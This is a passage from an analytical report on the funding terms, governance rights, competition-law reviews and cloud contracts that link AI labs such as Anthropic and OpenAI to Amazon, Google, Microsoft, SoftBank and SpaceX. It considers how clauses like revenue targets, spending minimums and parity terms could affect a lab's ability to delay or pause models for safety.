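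This arrangement clearly helps Anthropic because money becomes available as it starts to receive, and pay for, new capacity. But Amazon has to meet the milestones, so if it builds slowly, Anthropic gets both its computing and its funding late. Delays would lose Amazon sales, which is a good reason to expect it to build on time while demand is strong. If demand fell, Amazon might want to slow both its construction and its investment, just when Anthropic would find it hardest to raise money elsewhere.

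### Money that depended on OpenAI's restructuring

In October 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. Press reports at the time said that the investors could ask for their money back, or see it become debt, if OpenAI did not restructure its business and remove the cap on their profits within two years.

SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, set a tighter deadline for OpenAI to restructure. On 31 March 2025 it agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, and planned to pass $10 billion of that on to other investors. It would provide the first $10 billion in April and the rest around the end of the year. If OpenAI had not restructured by 31 December 2025, the total could fall to $20 billion.

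OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025, about two months before SoftBank's deadline and a year before the deadline set earlier. SoftBank paid the remaining money in December. It joined OpenAI's next round in February 2026 with another $30 billion, according to EcomCrew's *Amazon Just Committed $50 Billion to OpenAI*.

SoftBank's condition was more believable than the one on the $6.6 billion, because SoftBank still had its money and could decline to pay. OpenAI would have spent much of the $6.6 billion by late 2026, so investors who demanded it back might have damaged the company they partly owned. They would more likely have used that right as leverage to negotiate a lower price for their shares.

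These terms rewarded OpenAI for changing who could profit from it. The nonprofit's directors had to decide whether the change served the mission, knowing that a refusal or a long delay could cost the company $20 billion. Even directors who cared only about the mission would have felt that pressure, because the money was meant to pay for the research.

Even with these conditions, investors did not get everything in OpenAI's original plan. Five weeks after the SoftBank announcement, OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control. SoftBank still paid in full, so either its condition did not require the nonprofit to give up control or SoftBank chose not to enforce it. The deadline probably also strengthened the attorneys general's position, because they would have known that OpenAI needed their approval before the end of the year.

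### Amazon's $50 billion for OpenAI

On 27 February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Amazon had to buy $15 billion of preferred stock by 31 March. OpenAI announced that the other $35 billion would follow "in the coming months when certain conditions are met". The final deadline was 31 December 2028.

Amazon gave up control over when it would invest the $35 billion. According to the blog Mentat, which cites Amazon's filing, Amazon must invest if OpenAI files to go public or if a milestone, whose details Amazon redacted, is met. GeekWire reported that meeting the milestone could require Amazon to pay on five business days' notice, and that Amazon also withheld the events that would end its obligation and the definition of a material breach.

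Many outlets guessed that the milestone was AGI. The guess had some support, since Tom's Hardware cited a report by The Information, based on unnamed sources, that the money might depend on a listing or an "AGI milestone". Altman replied, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." That does not quite rule out a payment that falls due at AGI, which is a different term from one that ends the deal at that point.

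By July Amazon had reportedly completed the investment, more than two years early. AllMind dates OpenAI's statement about its confidential S-1 to 8 June 2026, so the listing condition is the more likely explanation. The contract's wording determines whether a confidential draft counted as filing to go public, and Amazon could also have waived the conditions.

A listing gives Amazon a market price for its stake and, eventually, a way to sell it. It also makes the lab publish accounts and contracts, as Anthropic's listing did, and other investors and regulators can use them. But it brings in shareholders who never negotiated with the lab or examined its mission.

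### Could a revenue target discourage a safety delay?

An investor choosing a condition should ask what it would do if the lab wanted to hold back a dangerous model.

| Condition | Who can most affect it | What it rewards | Effect of holding back a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue targets (Google–Anthropic) | Anthropic, and Google as supplier and reseller | Rapid sales growth | Could postpone or lose the payment |
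| Delivered capacity (Amazon–Anthropic) | Amazon | Building data centres on time | Probably no direct effect |
| Rent due on chips (Broadcom–Anthropic) | Broadcom and Anthropic | Leasing Broadcom's chips | No direct effect, but less revenue to repay a growing debt |
| Restructuring by a deadline (SoftBank–OpenAI) | OpenAI and the attorneys general | Changing investors' rights quickly | Probably no direct effect |
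| Filing to go public (Amazon–OpenAI) | OpenAI | Listing early | Could make a listing less attractive |

Suppose a lab will receive $10 billion if it earns $50 billion in a calendar year, and it expects to earn $51 billion. In October its testers find that a new model gives too much help with biological weapons, and they ask for two more months. The delay would cost $2 billion in sales, so the lab would finish the year at $49 billion and miss the target.

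If the lab misses the target, it forgoes the $10 billion but keeps the shares it would have given in return, so its loss depends on where else it can raise the money. If another investor will pay the same price, the lab loses only some time. If the new investor demands a 20% discount, the lab must give up shares worth $12.5 billion to raise $10 billion. The delay then costs the company and its owners $4.5 billion instead of $2 billion. If nobody else will invest and the lab has chip bills to pay, the missed instalment could threaten its survival.

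Anthropic is far from that last case. At the end of September its cash was nearly twice its computing bill for the following year, so it could afford to go without a payment from Google. The conflict is more serious for a lab running short of money. When Microsoft asked OpenAI for more revenue in 2022, OpenAI expanded its sales team, though there is no evidence that it shortened a safety test.

The parties can reduce the conflict without giving up the target. They could measure revenue over two years instead of one, so that a two-month delay matters less. They could also extend the deadline by the length of any delay the lab's safety committee orders. An investor may object that the lab would relabel ordinary engineering problems as safety problems. It would help to limit the extension to 90 days and to require the committee to sign its decision when it orders the delay and explain what the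 tests found.

None of the five conditions in the table ties payment to testing a model thoroughly or protecting its weights. An investor could hold back an instalment until outside testers had finished. The investor would have to pay whether the results were good or bad, because otherwise the lab would have a reason to look for lenient testers.

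## Board seats, votes and the legal tests for influence

Once a partner has paid its last instalment, it can no longer influence the lab by withholding money. Its influence over the lab's decisions then depends largely on the rights it negotiated, which can range from receiving a monthly report to holding a majority of the votes. Stronger rights protect the investment better, but they also make a competition authority more likely to treat the deal as a merger.

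| Right | What the partner can do | Main legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Information | See accounts, plans or technical results | Competitors sharing secrets; limits on trading the shares once the lab is listed |
| Consultation | Question managers and argue for another course | Can count towards "material influence" in the UK |
| Advance notice | Object or prepare before a decision takes effect | Early knowledge of a competitor's plans |
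| Board observer | Attend meetings and read the papers, without a vote | Access to a competitor's confidential discussions |
| Director | Vote on strategy and on the chief executive's job | Conflicting duties; US limits on competitors sharing directors |
| Veto | Stop particular decisions | Can amount to control if it covers the budget or strategy |
| Majority of votes | Choose the directors | Full merger review |

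### Information, consultation and advance notice

FTC staff found that at least one partnership let the cloud provider's executives consult with or advise the lab, and at least one gave the provider advance notice of important decisions. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers, has published more about who holds such rights. According to its *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), Amazon can consult with and advise Anthropic's managers on "significant business issues". The CMA blacked out the list of issues, so outsiders can't tell whether it includes model releases, for example.

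Google has a similar right under a side letter, a separate agreement that adds to the main contracts. The companies signed the first version in October 2022, according to the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024). The CMA learned of the rights in it only in April 2024, while looking into Amazon's deal. An investor should ask to see every side letter the lab has signed, including those with others, because a rival investor may have equal or better access.

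Consultation rights do not oblige a lab to take a partner's advice, so they help mainly when the partner hears of a decision early enough to argue against it. In November 2023 Microsoft had less than an hour's warning before OpenAI announced that it had dismissed Altman, according to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025). A contractual right to notice might have helped, but directors who are about to dismiss a chief executive have good reason not to tell a company that works closely with him.

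Some partners learn a lot about a lab without any contractual right to information. Anthropic warned investors that selling through cloud marketplaces gives the providers "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). Google, one of those providers, sells its competing Gemini models to many of Anthropic's customers. A lab can reduce the risk by requiring the partner to keep such information from staff who build or price competing models, though it may struggle to check that the partner complies.

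### Microsoft's observer and Reid Hoffman's two boards

In December 2023, the month after Altman's dismissal and return, Microsoft gained the right to appoint a non-voting observer to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. An observer would have made it less likely that the board would surprise Microsoft again. Microsoft gave up the right in July 2024, while the CMA was investigating the partnership.

Microsoft probably lost less than the headlines suggested when it gave up its right to observe OpenAI's board meetings. The FTC noted a company spokesperson's statement that Microsoft would continue to receive information from OpenAI and that there would be regular stakeholder meetings. Microsoft could no longer hear the directors' debates or read their papers, but it still had its contacts with OpenAI's managers. The CMA later cited the end of the observer right as a sign that Microsoft's influence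 had limits, so giving up the right seems to have helped Microsoft's legal position more than it reduced its access.

Hoffman had a much stronger position than an observer. According to the FTC, he served on the boards of Microsoft and OpenAI at the same time for over three years. He left OpenAI's board in March 2023, so he was a director of both companies when Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI that January.

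Microsoft did not appoint Hoffman. Its 2019 and 2021 agreements with OpenAI gave it the right to appoint a director to the nonprofit, but the CMA found that Microsoft never used that right, and the 2023 agreements dropped it. Someone who checked only Microsoft's appointees would have missed Hoffman.

A director of two companies owes duties to both, and even if he leaves the room when they negotiate with each other, he still knows what he has learned from each. This conflict mattered more in early 2023, when ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing chatbot were competing for users, than in 2019, when OpenAI had few products. Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a US competition law, generally bars one person from being a director of two competing corporations. It is less clear how the rule applies to a nonprofit that controls a competitor, or to a board observer.

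### Vetoes and majorities

Most investors with a large stake can veto a few decisions that could destroy the value of that stake, such as a sale of the company. The CMA described Microsoft's vetoes at OpenAI as mostly "typical financial investor protections". A veto over the annual budget, the business plan or the choice of chief executive gives an investor more influence, because the lab has to negotiate with the investor over how to run the business. The European Commission generally treats such vetoes as a form of control.

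An ordinary investor protection can give its holder significant influence at the right moment. In October 2024 OpenAI told the CMA that Microsoft had an incentive to use one of its rights, which the CMA redacted, to gain more influence during OpenAI's restructuring. The CMA classed the right as a financial protection, but thought the way Microsoft may have used it was consistent with a high degree of influence. OpenAI was not a neutral source, because it needed to settle the terms of the restructuring with Microsoft.

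Vetoes can also help a litigant argue that the partner is in control, as Microsoft's approval rights did in Musk v. OpenAI.

A partner cannot get a majority of the board's votes at OpenAI or Anthropic just by buying shares, because the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust choose most or all of the directors. According to internal documents in the FTC study, some of the companies thought a cloud provider could take over its partner lab, while others were less receptive to the idea. The provider would first have to persuade a board it did not choose.

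### When Class N shares can vote

Amazon's 14.6% of Anthropic and Google's 13.4% consist entirely of Class N shares, which can gain votes in two ways.

Amazon's shares generally gain votes in a sale only if the buyer is unaffiliated, so Amazon cannot use a sale to gain votes for itself. But a large sale could give a sizeable vote to a new shareholder whom nobody at Anthropic chose.

Class N holders can also vote where the law requires it. Delaware law generally gives a class of shareholders a separate vote on a charter change that would harm its rights. Amazon and Google hold about 3.7 billion Class N shares between them, probably most of the class, so together they could block a change that reduced those rights. The class vote would not help them stop a model's release or remove the chief executive.

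A simplified example shows how much the missing votes matter. A company has 100 ordinary shares, 12 of them owned by a partner. A founder share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and the voting ordinary shares split the other 49.9%. A trust elects its own directors separately.

| | Partner's shares vote | Partner's shares do not vote |
|---|---|---|
| Founder share | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| Partner's 12 shares | 6.0% | 0% |
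| The other 88 shares | 43.9% | 49.9% |
| Partner's say over the trust's directors | None | None |

The partner's 6% is 12% of 49.9%. As long as the founders agree with one another, they win votes with or without the partner, so the partner gives up very little by holding non-voting shares.

It gives up more if most of the founders cannot agree, because the founders' share of Anthropic's vote then follows the split among Class A holders. A partner with 12% of the voting shares would in effect have 12% of the general vote, which could decide a close contest for one of the three board seats the trust does not fill.

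A buyer of those 12 shares could have slightly more voting power at Anthropic than in the example, because some other shares do not vote. If Amazon and Google were the only Class N holders and Amazon sold 12% of Anthropic to an outside fund, the fund would have about 7% of the general vote.

### The caps on Amazon's and Google's stakes

Amazon also holds notes that can convert into more Class N shares, but only while its stake is no more than 12% of Anthropic. According to Cape Fear Advisors, the notes it held before the listing covered 1.84 billion shares, of which about 293 million converted at the listing. New notes cover the other 1.55 billion and can convert at the end of any quarter when there is room under the cap. Without the cap, Amazon would own 23.6% of the company.

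Amazon owns 14.6% despite its 12% cap. The cap almost certainly uses a total larger than the 13.2 billion shares outstanding after the listing, or leaves out some of Amazon's shares. Otherwise Amazon could not have converted any notes, because its other shares alone came to about 1.64 billion, or 12.4% of the shares outstanding. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares would be exactly 12% of about 16.1 billion, which is a plausible total if it includes some of the shares Anthropic may still have to issue, such as those for employees' options. The definition in the note agreement would settle the matter.

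Amazon also seems able to waive the cap, since the prospectus states that "Amazon has elected not to waive" it. The cap is therefore weak protection for Anthropic. At the $83 offer price, the shares still locked in notes are worth about $128 billion. If Anthropic repaid only the original loan of about $5.2 billion when the notes fell due, Amazon would lose more than $120 billion. Long before then, Amazon will probably waive the cap or sell existing shares to make room under it. Any shares it sells to outsiders will start to carry votes.

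Amazon's reason for keeping the cap is not public. Class N shares carry almost no votes, so the cap cannot be meant to limit Amazon's voting power. Amazon may want to avoid the regulatory attention that a stake of nearly a quarter would attract.

Google's limit looks firmer. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) reported in June that, according to court documents, Google held roughly 14% and its contract capped the stake at 15%. Google's agreement to buy $10 billion of shares at the listing allowed for a smaller purchase, with the rest of the money going into a note, if the full amount would have taken Google over an ownership threshold (*Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*, EconoTimes, 2026). Google bought the full amount. If the 15% limit still applies to outstanding shares, Google could invest about another $20 billion at $83 a share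 before reaching it.

### The UK test of material influence

The CMA can review an investment as a merger only if the investor gains enough control and the businesses are large enough. It recognises three levels of control. The lowest is material influence, the ability to affect a company's policy, including its strategy and commercial aims. The next is de facto control, the ability to decide that policy, and the highest is a controlling interest. Moving up a level can count as a new merger.

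Willkie, a law firm, advises that a stake of 25% or more will generally give an investor material influence, and a smaller stake may too if the investor also has, for example, a board seat. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority also considers loans, supply contracts and the investor's expertise. It looks at what an investor could do, so a right can count even if the investor has never used it.

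When the CMA examined the Anthropic deals, a deal met the size test if the target had UK turnover of more than £70 million or if the companies together supplied at least 25% of some product or service in the UK.

| Partnership | Influence or control | Size | Why the CMA could not go further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon–Anthropic, September 2024 | Not decided | Failed both tests | Size |
| Google–Anthropic, November 2024 | No material influence | Failed on turnover; share of supply not decided | Lack of influence |
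| Microsoft–OpenAI, March 2025 | Material influence since 2019, but no de facto control | Not decided | No increase in control |

#### Amazon and Google

Amazon's deal with Anthropic fell outside the CMA's powers because Anthropic was still small in the UK. The CMA did not decide whether Amazon had material influence, so the case does not show that it had none. The CMA did say that consultation rights could in principle contribute to material influence.

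Anthropic would almost certainly meet the turnover test now, even though the threshold rose to £100 million in January 2025. If only 1% of its third-quarter 2026 revenue came from the UK, that would be about $170 million in three months. A new review would still require a new deal or a change in Amazon's level of control.

The CMA concluded that Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic. Google had no votes and no right to a board seat, and Anthropic said that, as far as it knew, none of its trustees had ever worked at Google. Google had consultation rights, but other investors had the same or similar ones, and their interests might differ from Google's. Anthropic also bought computing and raised money elsewhere. Internal documents showed frequent contact between Google and Anthropic, but most of it was technical, and the CMA found no evidence that Anthropic was deferring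 to Google on commercial policy.

#### Microsoft

Microsoft told the CMA that it had been able to influence OpenAI's policy materially since 2019. The admission carried little risk, because the CMA normally has four months to act on a completed deal and could no longer review the 2019 investment. It could intervene only if Microsoft had since gone from material influence to de facto control.

OpenAI at first denied that Microsoft had even material influence over it. In September 2024 it changed its account, describing to the CMA Microsoft's position in relation to five critical inputs and giving examples of how Microsoft had used its leverage. OpenAI may have been more candid the second time, but by then it was also trying to loosen Microsoft's hold on it.

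The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a "high degree of material influence" over OpenAI through its funding, its supply of computing and its rights over OpenAI's technology. It examined a collaboration OpenAI discussed in 2023 with a company whose software competed with one of Microsoft's products. The collaboration did not go ahead, though redactions hide how far Microsoft was responsible. OpenAI's deal with Apple did go ahead, and Microsoft seems to have been content with it.

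The CMA did not find enough evidence that Microsoft controlled OpenAI, because OpenAI had found new investors, pursued deals with other companies and obtained computing elsewhere, sometimes against Microsoft's interests. The CMA also judged that Microsoft had influenced Altman's return in 2023 but had not driven events, since most of OpenAI's staff had threatened to leave.

The CMA gave particular weight to changes that made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft for computing. Microsoft had announced them in January 2025, six weeks before the decision and more than a year into the investigation. OpenAI's need for more capacity adequately explains the changes. But companies under review can improve their position by giving up rights before the authority decides, and the CMA might have found the case harder a year earlier.

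### Europe, the United States and the 2026 proposals

Willkie points out that many merger authorities outside the UK can act only if the investor has "decisive influence". The European Commission is one of them. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said in June 2024 that the Commission had looked at Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and concluded that Microsoft had not gained lasting control. That conclusion is consistent with the CMA's finding, because the EU's merger rules require more than material influence.

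In the US, companies generally have to notify the antitrust authorities before a large purchase of voting shares. Non-voting shares and convertible notes are usually exempt until they convert into voting shares, so a partner can build a large stake without giving notice. The authorities can still challenge a purchase that may substantially lessen competition. In its search monopoly case, the Justice Department asked a court in November 2024 to make Google sell its AI investments, including its stake in Anthropic. The department dropped that request in March 2025.

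Two FTC commissioners, Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson, dissented from the section of the agency's 2025 study on how the partnerships might affect competition. But Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, wrote that the study left "no doubt about the significant roles" the three cloud companies play in shaping AI products and markets. Ferguson, who became FTC chairman three days later, joined her statement. Their view carries some weight because they were sceptical of the study's warnings. However, a company can shape a market without directing a particular lab, so the statement is not evidence that Google influences Anthropic's decisions.

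Lina Khan, who opened the study as FTC chair, said in November 2026 that the cloud companies' stakes in Anthropic create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators, Lichtenberg reports.

The UK may make its test more predictable. On 20 January 2026, the government proposed fixed lists of factors for judging material influence and share of supply, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026). The consultation closed on 31 March. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the factors for material influence would stay the same and remain broad. The CMA could therefore probably still find that a partner has influence through its contracts, but it would have less room to rely on unusual rights that are not on the list.

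### Does having no vote mean having no influence?

Google had no votes, but the CMA still examined its consultation rights, expertise, contracts and internal documents. This would have been unnecessary if the lack of a vote had settled the question, so the case does not show that an investor without votes has no influence.

Microsoft's case shows that an investor can influence a lab without a board seat or broad voting rights. By 2023 Microsoft had no right to appoint a director at OpenAI, and its votes covered little beyond an investor's usual protections. Yet the CMA found that it had a high degree of influence, and Microsoft accepted that it could influence OpenAI's policy. The main difference from Google's relationship with Anthropic was that OpenAI had depended on one company for most of its money and computing, while Anthropic had alternatives.

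Under its guidance, the CMA can consider whether a company might avoid a strategy because it expects a conflict with its investor. If a lab drops a plan before mentioning it to its cloud provider, there will be no record of an objection, so the absence of such records in Google's case is reassuring but not conclusive. The decision also describes Anthropic as it was in 2024, before it made most of its current spending commitments to Google.

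A partner can also pressure a lab from outside. The Information's *Amazon’s Jassy Raised Concerns About Anthropic Model Before Trump Crackdown* reported in June 2026 that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns about an Anthropic model before the US government's crackdown. The order of events does not prove that he caused it. But officials are likely to listen to the head of a company that supplies, resells and partly owns the lab, whether or not the company's shares in the lab carry votes.

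## Cloud contracts: minimum spending, parity and access to models

Amazon has no vote on Anthropic's ordinary business, but Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. The contract would make it expensive for Anthropic to move the work it runs on Amazon's cloud elsewhere, or to stop doing that work.

The table lists the clauses to look for in a cloud contract. The last column contains suggested wording for negotiators, which is not taken from any signed contract.

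| Clause | Why a lab accepts it | Safer wording |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum spending | Cheaper computing and a reserved supply | Unspent amounts carry forward for two years; a safety pause extends the deadline |
| Exclusivity | The provider may build a data centre around the lab's needs | Lapses if the provider cannot supply what the lab asks for within 90 days |
| Parity | Access to the provider's business customers | Covers general releases only, and exempts safety fixes, limited tests and withdrawals |
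| Access to models and research | Investment, and a partner able to sell the models | The partner may host and test models, but may not use them or their outputs to train competing ones |
| Embedded engineers | Quick help when training runs or servers fail | A year's gap before an engineer works on the partner's own models |
| Financial reporting | Investors and suppliers want to know that the lab can pay | Quarterly figures, without customer names, for the partner's finance staff only |
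| Joint chip design | Chips that suit the lab's models | The lab keeps its own software and may adapt it for any chip |
| Termination | A long contract secures supply at a known price | The lab may leave on 90 days' notice; the provider must give a year's |

### Minimum spending

A minimum-spend commitment is a lab's promise to pay a cloud provider a set amount whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon require a "true-up" payment to cover any shortfall. If a lab promises to spend $12 billion in a year and uses only $9 billion of computing, it pays the other $3 billion and gets nothing in return.

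In return the lab gets a lower price. FTC staff found that some of the discounts in the partnerships were much larger than those providers advertised, such as Google's offer of about 56% off certain GPU services for customers who committed for three years. The staff could not tell how the labs' discounts compared with those that other large customers negotiate privately.

Anthropic told investors that its short-term computing capacity "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). It spent $5.0 billion on short-term capacity in the third quarter of 2026, about half of its compute and infrastructure bill, and gave this as one of two main reasons for that quarter's operating loss. The other was a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations.

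### How the investment comes back

FTC staff found that the partnerships required labs to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud. If a provider invests $4 billion in a lab that promises to spend $4 billion on the provider's services, it pays the cash immediately and gets it back over several years as sales. If it spends 70 cents to supply each dollar of service, its shares in the lab end up costing it $2.8 billion in chips, electricity and staff time.

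The provider saves that money only if the capacity would otherwise have sat idle. When chips are scarce, it could have sold that capacity to someone else for $4 billion, so the shares cost it the full amount. Circular spending therefore protects a provider best when demand is weak. It also makes the provider's cloud sales harder to interpret, because the provider has in effect paid for some of them.

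FTC staff found documents in which several companies linked their investment to the cloud contract, and Anthropic's 2026 agreements contain such a link. According to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), Amazon will provide its remaining money in steps of $5 billion as capacity milestones in its commercial agreements with Anthropic are met. Some of Google's later financing depends on conditions in computing agreements with other suppliers.

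The terms of Amazon's older notes also tie its investment to its commercial dealings with Anthropic. When Anthropic first filed its S-1, it still owed Amazon $6.2 billion on these notes. At maturity, Amazon can recover the debt by deducting it from what it owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements, which presumably include the sale of Anthropic's models through AWS. If Anthropic ran short of money, most of its lenders would have to wait for it to pay, but Amazon could withhold money it owed the lab.

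### What Anthropic owes and how it can leave

| Supplier | Commitment | Period | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google commits a serious breach and fails to remedy it |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to remedy it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Same, but it can also cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
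| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |

The three cloud minimums are from the S-1 amendment of 2 November, as Sean reports them. These figures can change quickly. Google's had been $114.5 billion in the original filing a week earlier. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that an amendment of 10 November raised Anthropic's total purchase and lease obligations from $895.4 billion to $900.9 billion, and the amount due in the twelve months after September from $69.8 billion to $70.7 billion. Anthropic amended the document again on 17 November, so a reviewer should check each minimum against the final prospectus.

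AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026) points out that about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion total relates to arrangements that a party can terminate or that depend on conditions, so Anthropic may never have to pay that money. The remaining $682 billion or so has no such terms. But the total leaves out an estimated $125–150 billion for further TPU capacity, which Google and other providers would deliver between 2028 and 2031.

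None of the three cloud contracts lets Anthropic leave because it has found a cheaper supplier or needs less computing. Microsoft's is slightly looser because it lets Anthropic leave if capacity isn't delivered. That may be useful, since Microsoft told investors in October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was running late. If Google or Amazon fell behind, Anthropic would have to show that the delay was a serious breach and give the provider a chance to fix it before it could leave.

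### Must a lab that pauses training still pay?

Under the terms Anthropic has described, it would still owe the minimums if it stopped training, because they are due "regardless of actual usage" and a decision to stop training is not a breach by the supplier. Zinner notes that the shortfall payments to Google and Amazon are subject to some adjustments and exceptions. Exceptions in such contracts often cover outages and late delivery. A reviewer who can see the full text should check whether any exception would cover a pause, and whether it matters who made the decision, the lab or a government.

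Anthropic gave investors a reason to take the possibility seriously when it warned that it might soon meet its scaling policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Rijo explains that this could trigger extra safety rules, though they would not necessarily require a pause.

A spending minimum makes pausing training more expensive because the lab can no longer save money by using less computing. Suppose a lab spends $1 billion a month on training that it expects to be worth $1.5 billion. If it pays only for what it uses, a month's pause costs it $500 million. If it has to pay for the computing anyway, the pause costs it $1.5 billion.

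The lab can reduce this cost by using the capacity for other work. FTC staff found that labs could spend their committed funds on training, answering customers' requests or storage. In late 2026 Anthropic was paying a high price for extra computing, so chips freed by a pause in training could have replaced some of it. A lab that paused when customers were also leaving would have less use for the freed chips.

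Anthropic could afford to pause training for several months. Sean calculates that the minimum payments on its three cloud contracts average about $34 billion a year if spread evenly over each contract. Half a year's payments would be about $17 billion, and the company held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Withdrawing models from sale would be more dangerous for the company than pausing training, because its bills would continue while its revenue fell. According to Kahn, its customers had contracts in June 2026 to buy only about $10.8 billion more from it.

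A supplier can fairly object that it has already built the data centres and has its own debts to pay. A compromise could keep the total minimum spend but extend the deadline by the length of the pause. The supplier would also have to offer the idle capacity to other customers and credit the lab with what they paid. During a shortage those payments might cover most of the cost, so the supplier would lose little.

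### Exclusivity and parity

An exclusivity clause bars a lab from using or selling through other cloud providers. In return, the provider may build things that no other customer needs, as Microsoft did when it built a supercomputer solely for OpenAI in 2020. But a lab with only one provider cannot take its work elsewhere when the price rises or capacity runs short.

FTC staff found exclusive or preferential terms in some agreements. More than one partnership restricted the lab from sharing certain benefits with other cloud companies. As part of its deal, one lab agreed that its partner could be described as its primary cloud provider.

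A large minimum spending commitment can have much the same effect as exclusivity. If a lab needs $12 billion of computing in a year and has promised to buy $11 billion of it from one provider, that provider's rivals can compete for only the remaining $1 billion. Anthropic works with several clouds, so none has exclusivity, but each minimum reduces how much of its computing Anthropic can move to another provider.

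A parity clause requires a lab to offer its models through a partner as early as it does elsewhere, or on terms as good. One cloud provider in the FTC study listed its "core ask" of its partner lab as receiving models and updates at the same time as the lab's other channels. It also wanted equal features, support, regional availability, prices and marketing, and it wanted the lab's salespeople to earn as much for selling the models through its cloud as through other channels.

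At least one lab accepted a far-reaching parity term. It effectively had to keep the models available through its partner's cloud on par with those it offered directly, so it could not release a new model itself before launching it on the partner's cloud, or attract customers to its own service with substantially better models. FTC staff did not name the lab, and the companies may have changed the term since 2024.

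A parity clause could affect safety as well as sales. A lab may want to release a powerful model first to a few hundred customers through its own service, where it can monitor use and shut off access quickly. A strict parity clause could prevent this, or force the lab to open the model to the partner's much larger customer base at the same time. If the clause also covers updates, a lab that has fixed a dangerous flaw might have to delay releasing the fix until its partner is ready to install it.

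Parity can also delay a release, which some people concerned about safety would welcome. The partner needs time to prepare its own launch and could use that time to test the model. But the partner will also want to start selling the model quickly, so the delay is a poor substitute for a review.

Parity clauses may not restrict some labs much. At least one lab in the FTC study intended to put its models on cloud platforms ahead of its own services, because it wanted the business customers there. Anthropic earned 48% of its revenue through cloud marketplaces in the first half of 2026, so a partner's threat to stop selling its models would be hard to ignore even without a parity clause.

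### Models, engineers and accounts

A provider that sells a lab's models has to be able to run them. FTC staff found that several partnerships went further, giving the provider access to core technology such as the models, training methods or source code. In some cases the provider could also test or commercialise that technology. One provider had access to its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them. It thought this "could both accelerate our development efforts" and show it the value of high-quality data.

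A lab that lets its cloud provider modify its models and sell the results may be helping to build its own competitor. It may also lose control over safety, because its decision to hold a model back, or to release it only with certain filters, may not bind the provider. The contract should require the provider to keep the lab's safeguards in place and to stop offering a model when the lab withdraws it.

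Labs can also get data from cloud providers, which hold large amounts of it from search, social media and office software. At least one lab sought, or planned to seek, training data from its partner's products. A reviewer should check that the partner's customers have agreed to this use, because otherwise the data could create legal problems for the lab.

Engineers carry knowledge that is harder to restrict. At least one partnership let employees of one company spend most of their time on teams at the other. One company in the study described these employees as "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology and intellectual property. Another document recorded an interest in having senior engineers and data scientists work with the partner on faster models, better fine-tuning and new designs.

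The labs received useful help in return. They met their providers regularly to resolve problems that were blocking their work. This help is valuable because a fault that stops a large training run can waste millions of dollars a day. However, the partner's visiting engineers may learn how a lab trains its models, and they keep that knowledge when they leave. A ban on copying documents would not cover most of what they learn, so a delay before they can join the partner's own model team is more useful.

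The contract in at least one partnership required the companies to share financial and performance data. At least one provider could see how many customers used the lab's own service. One company in the study called a lab's financial information "very sensitive". A provider that sees the lab's weekly sales will know when the lab is short of money, and could wait until then to renegotiate prices. As an investor, the provider has a fair claim to regular accounts, but it does not need them every week, and its sales team does not need to see them.

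### Designing chips together

Anthropic works on Amazon's Trainium chips with Annapurna Labs, the part of AWS that designs them, and in return gets chips better suited to its models.

The same work can make it harder for a lab to leave. Software written for one kind of chip may not run on another. Nvidia's widely used CUDA platform, for example, works only with Nvidia's chips. A lab that has spent two years adapting its code to Trainium would have to rewrite some of it to move to Google's TPUs, and could lose some of the savings. FTC staff warned that technical barriers like these could add to the switching costs the contracts impose.

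Anthropic can train and run models on more than one type of chip. This takes extra engineering work, but it gives the lab alternatives if a supplier raises prices or withdraws. A joint design agreement should leave the lab free to keep doing this. In particular, it should let the lab reuse its own methods and software, including any it develops during the joint project, on other companies' chips.

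### Can a supplier take its capacity back?

A lab also risks a supplier ending the contract. Cloud providers' standard terms usually let them suspend a customer that does not pay, breaks the law or puts other customers at risk. A lab spending $110 billion would presumably negotiate narrower terms, but outsiders cannot check whether Anthropic did. The S-1 exhibits that Rijo lists include no cloud service contract with Google, Amazon or Microsoft.

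In May 2026 Elon Musk's company SpaceX agreed to rent computing capacity at its Colossus data centre to Anthropic. SpaceX had earlier absorbed xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot. Musk wrote publicly that SpaceX could take the capacity back if Anthropic's AI did things "that harm humanity". The announcement of the deal did not mention this right, and it was unclear whether the contract included it, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*. The programmer Simon Willison noted that Musk himself would presumably decide what counted as harm.

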